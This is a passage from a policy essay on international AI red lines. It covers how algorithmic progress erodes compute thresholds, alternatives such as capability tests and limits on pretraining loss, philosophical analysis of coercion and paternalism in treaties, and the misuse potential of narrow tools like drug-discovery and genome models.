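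An alternative is to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that crossing a threshold should lead to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine what the developer must do. The translation model's developer would then have to file some paperwork, but the model would pass. The pathogen-design model would still go untested because its training compute falls below the threshold.

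### How better methods move the boundary

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate by describing a model's ability as

ability = *k* × log(operations) + *b*,

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* the quality of the training methods. They measured *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the methods stayed the same and only the size changed, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of

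e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

Even if compute stayed constant, better methods would add about 0.3 points a year on the same scale, which is more than half the 0.56-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10²⁶ operations today. The time until a developer can reach it with 10²⁴ is

log(10²⁶/10²⁴) / log 6 ≈ 2.6 years.

A treaty signed today that limited training compute to 10²⁴ operations would at first ban systems with that ability, but by the middle of 2029 a developer could train one legally. Two and a half years later, training one would take 10²² operations, or one week on sixteen chips.

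These dates are rough, because the estimates from the three Llama families range from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year. At fiftyfold, the number of operations needed would fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ in 14 months. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft assumes, the same fall would take 4.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2.

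Small models may also benefit less than large ones from algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of improvement at every size, but Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many methods help mainly in large training runs. The fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² could then take longer than the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴. A ban on large runs might slow it further by preventing researchers from testing those methods at the scale where they help most.

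Models from the leading companies already make a limit of 10²⁶ operations look too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were among the most capable in the world. Many used "considerably less", according to the passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026), and the count includes training after a model's first stage. backslashN calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. A reply points out that the largest models, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

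On compute alone, Aguirre's ceiling of 10²⁷ would have allowed nearly all of these models, with at least a tenfold margin. MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would almost certainly have stopped them, because they would have had to use less than a hundredth of the figure Kaplan gave. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models and that the company has supported 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic expects the lower threshold to bring more of its own models under regulation, which makes the proposal more credible.

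### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. Under MIRI's draft, the director-general could lower it immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change.

To keep banning the same level of ability, governments would have to divide the limit by six every year. Starting at 10²⁴, the limit would fall below GPT-3's training compute in about eight months, although a new model trained with that much compute would be far more capable than GPT-3. After 2.6 years the limit would reach 10²², and MIRI's draft does not even require reports of training runs that small. After four years it would be under 10²¹, an amount of computation that a single H100 can perform in less than two weeks.

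A single compute limit that keeps falling would eventually ban many tools. Better methods make a general model more dangerous at a given size, but they may only make a translation model better at translating. Because the same limit applies to both, the proportion of harmless systems among those banned would probably grow every year.

Regulators who use compute to trigger paperwork face the opposite pressure, to raise the threshold, because more models cross any fixed threshold as chips get cheaper and companies spend more. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise their thresholds. Raising the threshold to keep the list short will miss some of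 the efficient models that Kaplan described. Regulators who lower it to catch those models will have to examine many more harmless ones.

Separate compute limits would let governments lower the limit for general models while keeping a higher one for narrow models, so that a translation company would not have to ask for an exemption each year. Governments would need a reliable way to tell which models are narrow. A model built to design pathogens would count as narrow, so it would need its own rule.

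### Restricting research

Restrictions on research are meant to keep the compute limit from having to fall. If they slowed the improvement in methods from sixfold to 1.5-fold a year, a hundredfold reduction in the compute needed to train an equally capable system would take more than 11 years instead of 2.6. Ordinary tools could stay under a stable limit for much longer. The MIRI researchers also fear that, without such restrictions, people could eventually build dangerous AI on consumer computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be morally wrong to try.

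They believe states could enforce the restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and track who works where. That argument is weaker now that AI does part of the research. McCandlish expects AI to speed up progress even if training runs do not get much larger. Under MIRI's draft, a company could keep using its existing models, and some of those could help it look for banned methods. Inspectors would therefore have to examine the models' work as well as the employees'.

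Companies also guard their training methods closely. METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR did see that evidence, but an American laboratory would be much more reluctant to show its methods to a Chinese inspector, as would a Chinese laboratory to an American one.

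Research restrictions would probably slow the drift even if some people broke them, because methods spread more slowly when researchers can't publish them. But the restrictions would broaden the treaty. A university group working on cheaper training for hospital software would need to know whether its results could also improve frontier models, and often could not tell in advance.

### Testing ability instead

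Capability tests would correct the main fault of compute as a measure because they would test for danger directly. A translation model of any size would pass if it couldn't hack or design weapons, while a dangerous model would fail even if its developer had used little compute to train it. Regulators also wouldn't have to lower the limit each year.

But testing requires a model, and that model may already be dangerous during the test, as the Hugging Face breach showed. Developers could reduce this risk by testing partly trained versions. MIRI's draft would let inspectors demand such versions and pause a training run that showed worrying abilities. Tests are also falling behind models' abilities. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

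OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, a measure between compute and ability. The loss, which he expresses as perplexity, shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. He wants companies to agree on levels that they will not go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. Better methods lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so they would not weaken a limit on loss the way they weaken a limit on operations. A METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers loss much better than compute alone for that reason. A developer can also track the loss during training and stop before it reaches the limit.

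Pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, which rewards a model for solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Developers could also cheat. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) suggest that someone could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look weak. Larsen and his colleagues still think a limit on loss would be useful as part of a larger scheme.

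Kaplan also wants several measures at once. According to IT之家, they include tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors, and a waiting period similar to Amodei's. Such a scheme would be harder to evade than a compute threshold alone. But it would lose much of compute's appeal to treaty drafters, because two rival governments can agree on a count of operations more easily than on whether a model is good at avoiding supervision.

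McCandlish still regards computing power as an important foundation of AI development, so there is a good case for keeping a low compute threshold, but using it to trigger tests and basing what a developer may do on the results. Large tools would then be tested instead of banned. The threshold would still have to fall over time, but setting it too low would lead to an unnecessary test, which is much easier to justify to the maker of a translation program than a prohibition.

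## Whether worldwide control of tool AI is coercive or paternalistic

A rule that makes developers everywhere submit their models for testing needs some way to deal with those who refuse. Critics call worldwide control of tool AI coercive or paternalistic, often both, but these are different complaints. Coercion means making someone comply by threatening them, while paternalism means restricting people for their own good. A law against poisoning a river is coercive but not paternalistic, because it threatens polluters to protect other people. Paternalism can also occur without threats, as when a doctor hides a diagnosis to spare a patient distress.

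### What counts as coercion

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* reduces to six conditions. Suppose a coalition of states wants to stop a country outside its treaty from training a very large AI model. On Nozick's account, the coalition coerces the country if and only if:

1. the coalition aims to keep the country from choosing to train the model;
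2. it communicates a claim to the country;
3. the claim indicates that, if the country trains the model, the coalition will do something that makes training less attractive than not training;
4. the country finds the claim credible;
5. the country does not train the model;
6. part of its reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

On Nozick's account, if the country trains the model anyway and suffers an embargo, the coalition has only attempted coercion. Bombing a data centre without warning is force rather than coercion, because it doesn't work through the other side's choice, but that hardly makes it more acceptable.

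The conditions leave open how to tell a threat from an offer. "We will sell you chips if you stay under the limit" and "we will stop selling you chips if you exceed it" can describe the same policy. Philosophers compare the result of refusing with a baseline. Nozick's baseline is the "normal or expected" course of events, which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his example, an owner who regularly beats a slave promises to spare him one beating if he does a task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. Where the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

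Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is the standard work, always uses the moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is coercive if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually because its rights would be violated, and if the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

Wertheimer's and Nozick's accounts can give different answers about AI treaties. A country probably has no right to buy another country's best chips, so on Wertheimer's account, a coalition that sold them only to members would be bargaining hard rather than coercing non-members. On Nozick's account, a country that had bought chips freely for years could call losing them a threat. An embargo on medicine would very likely be coercive on both accounts.

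Coercion can also be justified. States threaten thieves with prison, and Immanuel Kant defended such coercion as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom, because the threat restricts the thief to protect the freedom of others. Someone who objects that a treaty is coercive therefore also has to show that the coercion is unjustified.

### Countries that never joined

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a treaty binds only the states that consent to it. But a developer in a country that refused to join could endanger every member country, so most advocates of a worldwide ban want some way to pressure countries that stay out.

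Leahy and Alfour suggest several kinds of pressure to enforce a ban on superintelligence. States could restrict exports to countries that build data centres above a certain level. They could impose sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that "automate too much of their economy" or put general-purpose AI into their military command systems. They would also have a right to defend themselves against a country that pursued superintelligence.

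The sanction on automation is hard to reconcile with a campaign that wants to ban only superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour give no figure for "too much" automation, and a country could automate its ports, farms and tax offices with programs that are clearly not superintelligent. A defender might reply that an automated economy could switch quickly to making weapons and would be hard to restrain later. But that argument would equally justify sanctions on a country for having a large steel industry, because it is about national power in general.

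Yudkowsky and Soares, whose If Anyone Builds It website carries one of the draft treaties, would start with persuasion. In the site's *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, they argue that a government that understood superintelligence would not want to build it, because doing so would be suicide. A reckless leader might accept a 5% chance of killing everyone for a 95% chance of great wealth and power, but they think the real odds are far worse. If a leader still rejected a ban, the major powers could announce that they would treat any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own survival. As a last resort, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military action, and even war if the other country escalated.

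The limited American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, which has been cited as a precedent, is a weak one for attacking a country that never accepted a ban, because Iran had joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons.

Some writers openly advocate "coercive cooperation", in which a group of states would announce in advance which AI projects it would not tolerate outside a common framework. The group would respond to violations first with trade restrictions, then with cyberattacks and sabotage, and in the extreme case with missile strikes on data centres. Supporters call the announcement a warning rather than a threat because the states want safety and offer cooperation in return. However, Nozick's six conditions for coercion do not depend on that motive. Wertheimer's account offers a better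 defence. If no country has a right to expose the rest of the world to a serious risk of extinction, stopping a country from doing so does not leave that country worse off than it ought to be. This defence depends on the evidence of danger, though, and a coalition that misjudged the evidence might start a war over a harmless data centre.

If a coalition threatened a country with air strikes to make it sign a treaty, the treaty might also be void. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties invalidates treaties procured by an unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no such rule for economic pressure.

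Even where threats were lawful, they would work better against some countries than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications for theories of coercion* notes that no central authority exists to make enforcement between states predictable and just. It also notes that a threat is hard to believe when carrying it out would seriously harm the threatening side. A coalition could credibly threaten a data centre in a small country, but hardly anyone would believe the same threat against the United States or China, which have nuclear weapons and the most advanced AI companies. The coercion would therefore fall mainly on countries that are unlikely to build superintelligence anyway.

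### The American objection to central control

The United States is the country best able to resist such pressure, and it also most firmly rejects an international regulator. Michael Kratsios (2026), who directs science and technology policy at the White House, stated its position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He compared the fear of AI with the fear that held back nuclear power for decades, and warned that rules made in the name of safety could increase the danger of tyranny. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he told the Security Council in September that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" and that each country's representatives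 should legislate for their own people.

He is largely right about local harms. If one country allows AI to mark school exams and its neighbour forbids it, neither suffers from the other's choice. But Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* objects that sovereignty would not protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad caused with AI's help, or from a cyberattack that copied itself around the world. Other countries could say the same about accidents at American companies. A government that lets its developers endanger foreigners is also deciding on behalf of people who never elected it.

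The administration is more flexible in practice. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, discussed coordinating with allies on certain security threats in June, and that the White House sees "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. The understanding with China about human involvement in major military operations also limits what the United States may do with AI. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition".

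The United States itself puts economic pressure on other countries. On 15 November the State Department announced a declaration by the United States and nine partners that called for joint action against "economic coercion" in AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The next day the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad. By Nozick's test, such export controls can be coercive whether or not a treaty authorises them. The American position is therefore better understood as opposition to a central regulator than to coercion.

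China's government objects instead to closed, exclusive groupings, as its foreign ministry said in response to the declaration, but it is not against international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Both powers can accept some limits on AI but disagree about who should set them.

### The right to leave

A government can accept limits more comfortably if it can later withdraw. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state generally cannot leave unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state may also leave after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw, but only if the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change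 radically transforms what it still has to do.

Lennart Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this exception would most likely arise if a country outside an AI treaty gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members. Finke examined arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole treaty. Some let individual members leave. A party to the NPT, for example, may withdraw if it explains which extraordinary events led it to do so. Other members may dispute the explanation, and the UN still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate.

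Finke recommends allowing members to withdraw from a limit on training compute with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that saw an outsider start to build one could withdraw before the outsider finished. About 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer notice. Finke would combine this right to withdraw with a fixed period of restrictions, at the end of which a new organisation would specify the conditions for developing AI safely.

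A right to leave after four months' notice makes it easier for a government to join a ban, but also easier for the ban to collapse. If one major developer gave notice, its rivals might do the same within days, because none would want to wait four months while the first prepared to race ahead.

The right to leave a treaty also means less if its members threaten non-members. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's approach, a government that withdrew could still expect an attack if it tried to build superintelligence. This is defensible because superintelligence would endanger other countries regardless of who had signed. But if the treaty also covered scheduling software and translation programs, members would have no good reason to punish a country that left to use those tools, since it would endanger nobody.

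### Chips, research papers and prison sentences

Governments would also enforce red lines against companies and individuals. Under the classic test in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), society may restrict a person's liberty only to protect others. This clearly permits a law against helping terrorists make a pathogen. It is less clear whether it permits restricting people whose own work is harmless but gives others the means to do something dangerous.

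Chip monitoring would directly affect few people, since hardly anyone owns a cluster large enough for the inspectors MIRI proposes to watch. However, a repressive government could use chip suppliers' customer records to find out which newspapers or opposition groups were using AI. Inspectors mainly need to know how much computation a customer has bought and whether it went into one large training run, so a treaty could forbid them to record much else.

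Restrictions on research are more troubling. Leahy and Alfour complain that American AI companies publish key results, make important data public and lose employees to foreign competitors. They point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin publish critical details of the F-35 fighter. The comparison is reasonable for complete instructions for building a frontier model. It doesn't work for most AI research, because a cheaper way of training models, unlike a fighter design, has thousands of uses.

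Nozick asked whether someone who forces you not to do one thing also forces you not to do another thing that requires it. He left the question open, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that it is a problem for definitions that tie coercion to particular acts. If you need a banned training method to build hospital software, then in practice the ban also forces you not to build the software.

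Severe penalties, such as life imprisonment in ControlAI's British draft, make an unclear law more worrying. Mill thought that legal penalties for unpopular opinions did most of their damage by adding to the stigma, which led people to hide their views. Similarly, a cautious university might drop lawful research on efficient training because its lawyers were unsure where the legal boundary was and did not want to risk prosecution.

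### Which red lines are paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, defines paternalism as interfering with another party's liberty or autonomy, without that party's consent, only because one believes that the party will benefit. Mill rejected almost all such interference with competent adults, but Dworkin argues that it is justified in a significant range of cases. Even Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would lose all their later freedom. Dworkin also suggests that people who know their own weaknesses might agree in advance to a law requiring them to wear seat belts.

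A law can restrict one person to protect another. Banning cigarettes to protect smokers restricts the manufacturer, but the ban is still paternalistic because informed smokers accept the harm. Stopping a factory from polluting the air is not paternalistic, because it protects people who never agreed to breathe the smoke. Dworkin's definition gives the following results for some commonly proposed red lines.

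| Red line against | Whom it mainly protects | Paternalistic? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI help with pandemic weapons | People who might catch the disease | No |
| Autonomous cyberattacks | Owners and users of the computers under attack | No |
| Mass surveillance | People under surveillance | No |
| Superintelligence | Everyone, including people who want it | No, if the aim is to protect those who don't |
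| AI that poses as human | People who don't know they are talking to a machine | Hardly, since they can't consent to a trick they don't know about |
| Mass manipulation | Its targets and everyone affected by what they do | Partly |
| Harmful AI companions for adults | Users | Mostly |
| Harmful AI companions for children | Children | Yes, but with a much stronger justification |

A ban on superintelligence would override the wishes of some people who would accept the risk, such as a patient with no other hope of a cure, but it would do so to protect others. Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to paternalism when they assume that a government that refuses a ban does not understand its own interests. Mill argued that if a man is about to cross a damaged bridge and cannot understand a warning, a passer-by may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he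 knows and still wants to cross. Yudkowsky and Soares would stop people from building superintelligence even if they understood the risk and accepted it. Given their view of the danger, they have a good reason, because everyone else would bear the risk too.

Manipulation can harm people other than those manipulated. Someone persuaded by a chatbot to follow a foolish diet mainly harms themselves. But if the chatbot's owner uses it to win an election by deceiving millions of voters, the people who were not deceived also have to live under the new government. A red line against manipulating whole populations therefore has a good non-paternalistic justification. A ban on every unusually persuasive system would lack that justification, and it would stop adults from hearing arguments they might want to hear.

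Adults who use companion chatbots are much like smokers. If a company hides the fact that it designed its chatbot to make users dependent, those users have not given informed consent, and even a strict follower of Mill could support compulsory warnings. A government could also require break reminders that users can switch off. These measures are not red lines, because adults can still choose to use the chatbots. An outright ban would go further than Mill would allow, and a worldwide ban would require governments with very different ideas about religion, sex and loneliness to agree on what is good for a lonely adult.

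Whether a restriction is paternalistic can depend on its motive, because Dworkin's definition requires the user's good to be the only reason for it. ControlAI's draft would restrict systems that cause psychosis or prolonged isolation, partly because ControlAI sees skill at manipulation as a step towards superintelligence. To that extent, the restriction protects the public and is not paternalistic.

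For children, the burden of proof falls on those who oppose protection rather than those who propose it. Even so, each country can regulate products sold to its own children, so an international agreement would help mainly with companies that serve children from abroad.

### Who decides for poorer countries

A rule that protects a poor country's neighbours by stopping it from using a dangerous biology model is not paternalistic either. It may still be unfair if a few rich countries write the rule and keep such models for themselves. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council in September that developing countries should not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" that they had not adequately helped to shape. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026) also quotes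 Bangladesh's foreign minister, who counted 128 delegations that had talked about AI in this year's debate, up from five delegations four years earlier.

Developing countries have a lot to lose from careless restrictions on AI tools that threaten nobody. The World Bank said in August that AI could give them a century's worth of development in a decade if they quickly improved electricity, internet access and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects a much smaller gain, about 4% added to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right circumstances, but even that would be a lot to give up.

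But few of the speeches demanded freedom from all international rules. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Pakistan supported slowing frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". President Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and President Lee of South Korea proposed a global hub so that no country would miss out on the benefits. Belize's prime minister, John Briceño, said that well-governed AI could widen access to knowledge and improve public services. Most of these governments want to share in the technology and help set the rules.

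Kratsios also says that a focus on safety "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy", and he offered those countries American technology, loans and volunteers. But a country that relied on this offer would still depend on US government decisions. Kratsios criticised the previous administration for a rule that had put India and other partners in a second tier of buyers, and a later president could introduce a similar rule. China offers an alternative. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization without the United States, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). Two rival suppliers give poorer countries more bargaining power than one, but neither is offering them control.

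The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a possible model for a fairer bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits other members to helping them do so. An AI treaty could likewise guarantee members access to medical, scientific and educational tools, and perhaps to computing power, if they renounced dangerous systems.

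The nuclear bargain has two weaknesses that would probably recur in an AI agreement. The same enrichment plants can make reactor fuel and material for bombs, and Iran argued with Western governments for decades over what the right to peaceful use included. Governments would have similar arguments over general AI models. The NPT also let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. They promised to pursue disarmament but still have thousands of warheads between them.

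A ban on superintelligence would be more equal in this respect, because no country could have it, but the rules for smaller systems might not be equal. Under the revised MIRI draft, a Kenyan university wanting to train a medium-sized medical model would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, while companies in those two countries kept the powerful models they already had. The earlier draft's 15-member council could have given other regions a vote. That would not loosen the limit, but Wagner's complaint was about who makes the rules.

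### What consent can justify

A company that released a model that could design pathogens would endanger people in every country, almost none of whom would have agreed to the risk. Developers' complaint that a treaty would bind them without their consent has to be weighed against this. Sam Altman told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, Dario Amodei gave a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons as an example of a narrow agreement that every country could support (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists the ban among his proposals).

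The reply that AI systems endanger people who never agreed to the risk justifies control only in proportion to that risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians who never agreed to it, and governments license drivers instead of banning cars. A translation program poses so little risk to foreigners that their lack of consent gives them no claim against its maker.

States can also consent to limits on themselves. Leahy and Alfour want agreements that take effect only once a critical mass of countries has joined, so that no country has to disarm first and hope others follow. This protects members from each other, but a few reluctant countries can block the whole agreement. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named states and has never entered into force. Conditional entry also doesn't protect countries that stay out, which face more pressure as the coalition grows.

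A government that signs a treaty does not always represent its people. The philosopher Thomas Pogge points out that autocrats sign agreements on behalf of people they repress, and that rich countries then enforce those agreements. Nicole Hassoun argues that international institutions are legitimate only if the people subject to their coercive rules can consent freely. A country that signs an AI treaty because it cannot get chips any other way has consented only in a limited sense. Its consent would mean more if it had guaranteed access to useful tools and a real vote.

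### Where the objections succeed

The objections about coercion and paternalism are strong enough to rule out worldwide control of tool AI in general. Most tools put nobody abroad at risk, so other countries have no good reason to threaten a government that allows them. For the same reason, sanctions against a country for automating its economy are unjustified, and so is a worldwide ban on AI companions for adults, whatever individual countries decide.

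Other objections apply at least as strongly to a ban on superintelligence. People who want that ban made all the proposals for military force, limits on research and life imprisonment, and the ban would override national sovereignty as much as any rule about tools. Its supporters can answer that the danger is great enough to justify the coercion. That may well be right, but it depends on the size of the danger, not on whether the system is a tool.

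A ban on AI help with pandemic weapons is not paternalistic, because it protects others who might catch the disease. The sovereignty objection is also weak, since an epidemic would spread beyond the country that allowed it to start. Both points hold even if the AI that helped design the pathogen was a narrow program that acted only when a scientist asked it to.

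## Tools that cross dangerous capability thresholds

A program that only answers questions can still help a scientist who wants to cause a pandemic. Supporters of capability-based coverage therefore argue that a system can be dangerous because of what it enables a person to do, and that a red line exempting tools would leave a serious gap.

### Danger from what a system enables

The argument has three steps:

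1. A red line against a catastrophe should cover AI systems that make the catastrophe substantially more likely.
2. A system can make it more likely by giving people an ability they would otherwise lack.
3. A system can give people that ability without acting on its own.

It follows that a system with no autonomy can cross a dangerous capability threshold.

Some simple arithmetic makes the argument more precise. Suppose *N* people would try to cause a disaster that would kill *H* people, and each would succeed with probability *p₀* without the tool and *p₁* with it. If both probabilities are small, the tool adds about

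*N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) × *H*

expected deaths. Researchers call the difference *p₁* − *p₀* uplift. If 100 people would try to start an epidemic and a tool raised each one's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. The tool's autonomy does not appear in the formula. An agent brings an additional risk, that it will do harm nobody intended, but a tool can provide a lot of uplift without that risk.

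*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, describes two ways AI could add to the danger. AI could lower the barriers to entry, so that more people could do what only experts can do now, or it could raise the ceiling of harm by letting experts make something more harmful. In the formula, lower barriers increase *p₁* for many unskilled people, while a higher ceiling increases *H* for a few skilled ones. A treaty that set a threshold for "substantial" help would have to specify whom the tool was helping, because advice that greatly improves a beginner's chances may be useless to an expert.

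*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) also proposes judging AI by what it can do, counting a system as weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause harm, whatever its developer intended. The paper notes that the Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than one of Nvidia's high-end chips. Small programs can therefore help to kill people, which matters for a red line on autonomous weapons. But these programs do not cause mass or irreversible harm, and the proposed definition is much too broad for a worldwide ban. It also includes systems that create an advantage in conflict, which could apply to good software for delivering fuel.

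Punishing people who misuse tools, without restricting the tools themselves, is enough for most crimes, but it does little to deter someone who is willing to die, and it cannot undo a pandemic. States already restrict some materials, such as certain ingredients of nerve agents, because of what people could make with them. An AI tool that provided comparable help could deserve similar treatment. Whether existing tools do depends largely on how much help they provide.

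### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

In 2022, Urbina and colleagues described an experiment with a model that their company used to design medicines. The model normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers redirected it to look for them, it proposed about 40,000 in under six hours, including known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

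The researchers published the result as a warning, and nobody made any of the molecules. The review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that the experiment therefore showed how easily someone could redirect a medical model, but not how poisonous the new molecules would be. The model was a tool by any of the usual definitions, because it did one job and took no action in the world.

However, the main obstacle to a chemical attack is making and spreading the weapon, not finding a poisonous molecule, and a list of 40,000 candidates doesn't help with making or spreading one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained chemists and plenty of money, used sarin, a nerve agent known since the 1930s, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than one might expect from such a lethal chemical. A new molecule might escape the lists that customs officers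 use, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already forbids making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, listed or not. The organisation that enforces the convention has begun to list possible misuses of AI, in a March 2026 report cited by the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

The 2022 experiment is therefore good evidence that people can turn a passive tool to a dangerous purpose, but it does little to show that such a tool could cause a catastrophe. Biology is more worrying because a pathogen can spread by itself.

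### The first working genomes designed by AI

A genome language model learns patterns in genetic code, as a chatbot learns patterns in words, and can generate new sequences. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues report using two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete viruses. They posted the results in September 2025 and published them in *Science* in August 2026.

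The researchers chose to design bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. They used ΦX174 as their template. Its small genome was the first DNA genome ever sequenced, in 1977, according to Science News' *AI generated its first working genome*. The researchers made 302 of the most promising designs and tested them on the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Sixteen worked, according to IBTimes UK's *First AI to Design Brand New Viruses Leads Scientists to Warn*.

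Combinations of the new viruses killed two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to natural relatives of ΦX174, so similar designs might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot cure.

According to Pappas in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*, the AI-designed viruses are also more than 90% similar to known phages, and they endanger only *E. coli*. As a precaution, the team had excluded viruses that infect people, animals or plants from the training data. The experiment doesn't show that the models could design a virus that spreads between people. Such a virus would have to get past the human immune system and survive passing from one person to another.

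But the precaution was voluntary, the model is open-source, and other researchers have already adapted it for new tasks. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that nobody knows how training data translate into ability. A model might need examples of a dangerous virus to design one, or it might extrapolate from a more general collection, which would be much harder to prevent. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote in *Science* that nobody should use such training data to generate pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants, according to CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*. Such a ban would be a red line for a tool, since a genome language model pursues no goal and leaves every physical step to people.

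### What biological tools could not do in 2025

*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a US National Academies committee, examined the same question before the phage result appeared. It compared three harmful tasks and found that the tools became less capable as the biology became more complex. Some of its findings now need updating, partly because of the phages and partly because of a more recent assessment, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), by Kaelber, who uses AI in bioengineering and studies how viruses move between species.

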